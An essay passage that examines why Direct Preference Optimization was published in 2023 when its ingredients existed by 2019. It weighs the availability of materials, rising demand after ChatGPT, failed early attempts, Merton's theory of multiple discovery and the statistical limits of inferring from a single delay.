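Yuan and colleagues posted RRHF, which trains on ranked responses without PPO, in April 2023. SLiC-HF followed on May 17, Inverse Preference Learning on May 24 and DPO on May 29. Only the last two expressed the reward in terms of the network they were training.

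The DPO experiments, however, make it possible to separate the availability of materials from demand. The last column below is inferred from the dates of the models and data.

| Experiment | Model | Data | Could have run by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | GPT-2 large (2019) | Film reviews (2011) and a sentiment classifier | 2019 |
| Reddit summaries | GPT-J (2021) | Human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | 2021 |
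| Answers to users | Pythia (2023) | Anthropic's dialogue comparisons (2022) | 2022, with GPT-J |

The second and third experiments used GPT-4 as the judge. It didn't exist until 2023, but human raters could have judged the outputs instead. The movie-review experiment needed no human judgments.

Ziegler and colleagues had also released code, a 124-million-parameter model, fine-tuned versions of it and some of their human labels. An outsider in 2019 could have tested a DPO-type loss on a small scale and compared it with a public PPO model. A lack of computing power wasn't the barrier either. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, praised DPO in a letter titled *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*.

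Later releases mostly made it easier to convince people. Sharma says the team tried to use other people's PPO models where it could, because critics could always suspect that the team hadn't tuned its own well enough. By the spring of 2023, public tools and models made it possible to compare against PPO at a scale of billions of parameters.

So a shortage of materials explains when the full paper appeared, but not when the idea did. Growing demand better explains the timing of the idea. After ChatGPT, far more people wanted to train a language model on preferences, and many of them had no working PPO system.

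Inverse Preference Learning fits this explanation less well, because its experiments trained simulated robots on existing data and didn't depend on open language models or ChatGPT. It did need a way to compute a reward from a Q-function, which IQ-Learn had supplied about two years earlier, in 2021. This timing supports the view that reversing the problem was the difficult part, and that the tools for doing so had only recently become familiar.

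The two groups that reached the same idea in one week were both at Stanford. Their timing is therefore weaker evidence that the field was ready for the idea than it would be if the groups had been distant.

### An earlier attempt may have failed

Someone could also have tried the loss before 2023, seen poor results and given up. This is more plausible because DPO didn't work for everyone at first. Lambert recalls that people didn't find the right data and settings until about the fall of 2023. In December of that year, Interconnects described a wait of about six months before DPO was shown to work.

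The difficult setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network. Successful runs used unusually low values such as 5 × 10⁻⁷. Researchers at Nvidia used a rate 18 times higher and found that DPO performed slightly worse than PPO. The developers of the Starling model saw no significant improvement in a preliminary test of DPO, which they attributed to their starting model's earlier preference training.

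Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model with a learning rate of 1.77 × 10⁻⁵, about 35 times the rate that later worked for DPO. A researcher who put the log-ratio into that code without changing anything else might well have damaged the language model. The comparison is rough, since the right learning rate also depends on the model and the batch size. And Rafailov's team reported good results with almost no tuning.

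Nothing published directly supports this, but that doesn't rule it out, because failed experiments are rarely published.

### Multiple discovery and delayed recognition

If the sociologist Robert Merton was right, the quiet years before May 2023 are more surprising than the cluster of that month. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to belong to one person only because the others stopped when they learned that someone had beaten them. He counted scientists' haste as evidence, since people who rush to publish expect a rival to get there. Finn's advice to the DPO team is an example of this haste.

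Merton thought a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The knowledge needed for DPO existed by 2019, but the problem didn't get enough attention until after ChatGPT.

A hypothetical example shows how much attention could matter. Suppose ten people worked on training language models from preferences during the 38 months before ChatGPT, and 300 did during the six months after it. That would be 380 person-months of work before ChatGPT and 1,800 after. More than four-fifths of the work would have taken place in the last six months, and a delay of 44 months would look fairly short.

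This argument would explain any delay equally well, because one can always say that too few people were looking. To test it, one would have to count the researchers who worked on the problem each year and check whether comparable ideas appeared in proportion to the effort.

Research on delayed recognition studies a different kind of delay, in which a paper attracts little notice for years and then many citations. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) measured this by drawing a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year. They then added up how far each year's count fell below the line, relative to that count. Across about 22 million papers, they found that long delays were not rare and that the later attention often came from another field.

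The formula's history only slightly resembles that of a paper that goes unnoticed for years and then becomes famous. Researchers had used the formula continuously, starting in robotics and control, before it became famous through language models. DPO was also recognized quickly, as a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS within seven months. The step to DPO depended on a consequence of the formula that nobody had written down, and citation data can't measure the neglect of an unwritten result.

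### How much one delay can show

The case shows that a short and valuable piece of algebra can go unpublished for 44 months after all its parts appear in one well-known paper, but one case is very little evidence of how long such delays usually last.

If ideas of this kind have a constant chance of discovery each month, a single wait of 44 months is compatible, at the 95% level, with an average wait of anywhere from 12 months to 145 years. The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful, because the chance probably rose sharply once more people were looking.

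Selection bias also affects this question. People ask about DPO's delay because the step looks easy in retrospect and turned out to be useful. They don't ask about ideas that were found within a week, which makes the typical wait look longer than it is. They also can't count ideas that nobody has found yet, which makes it look shorter.
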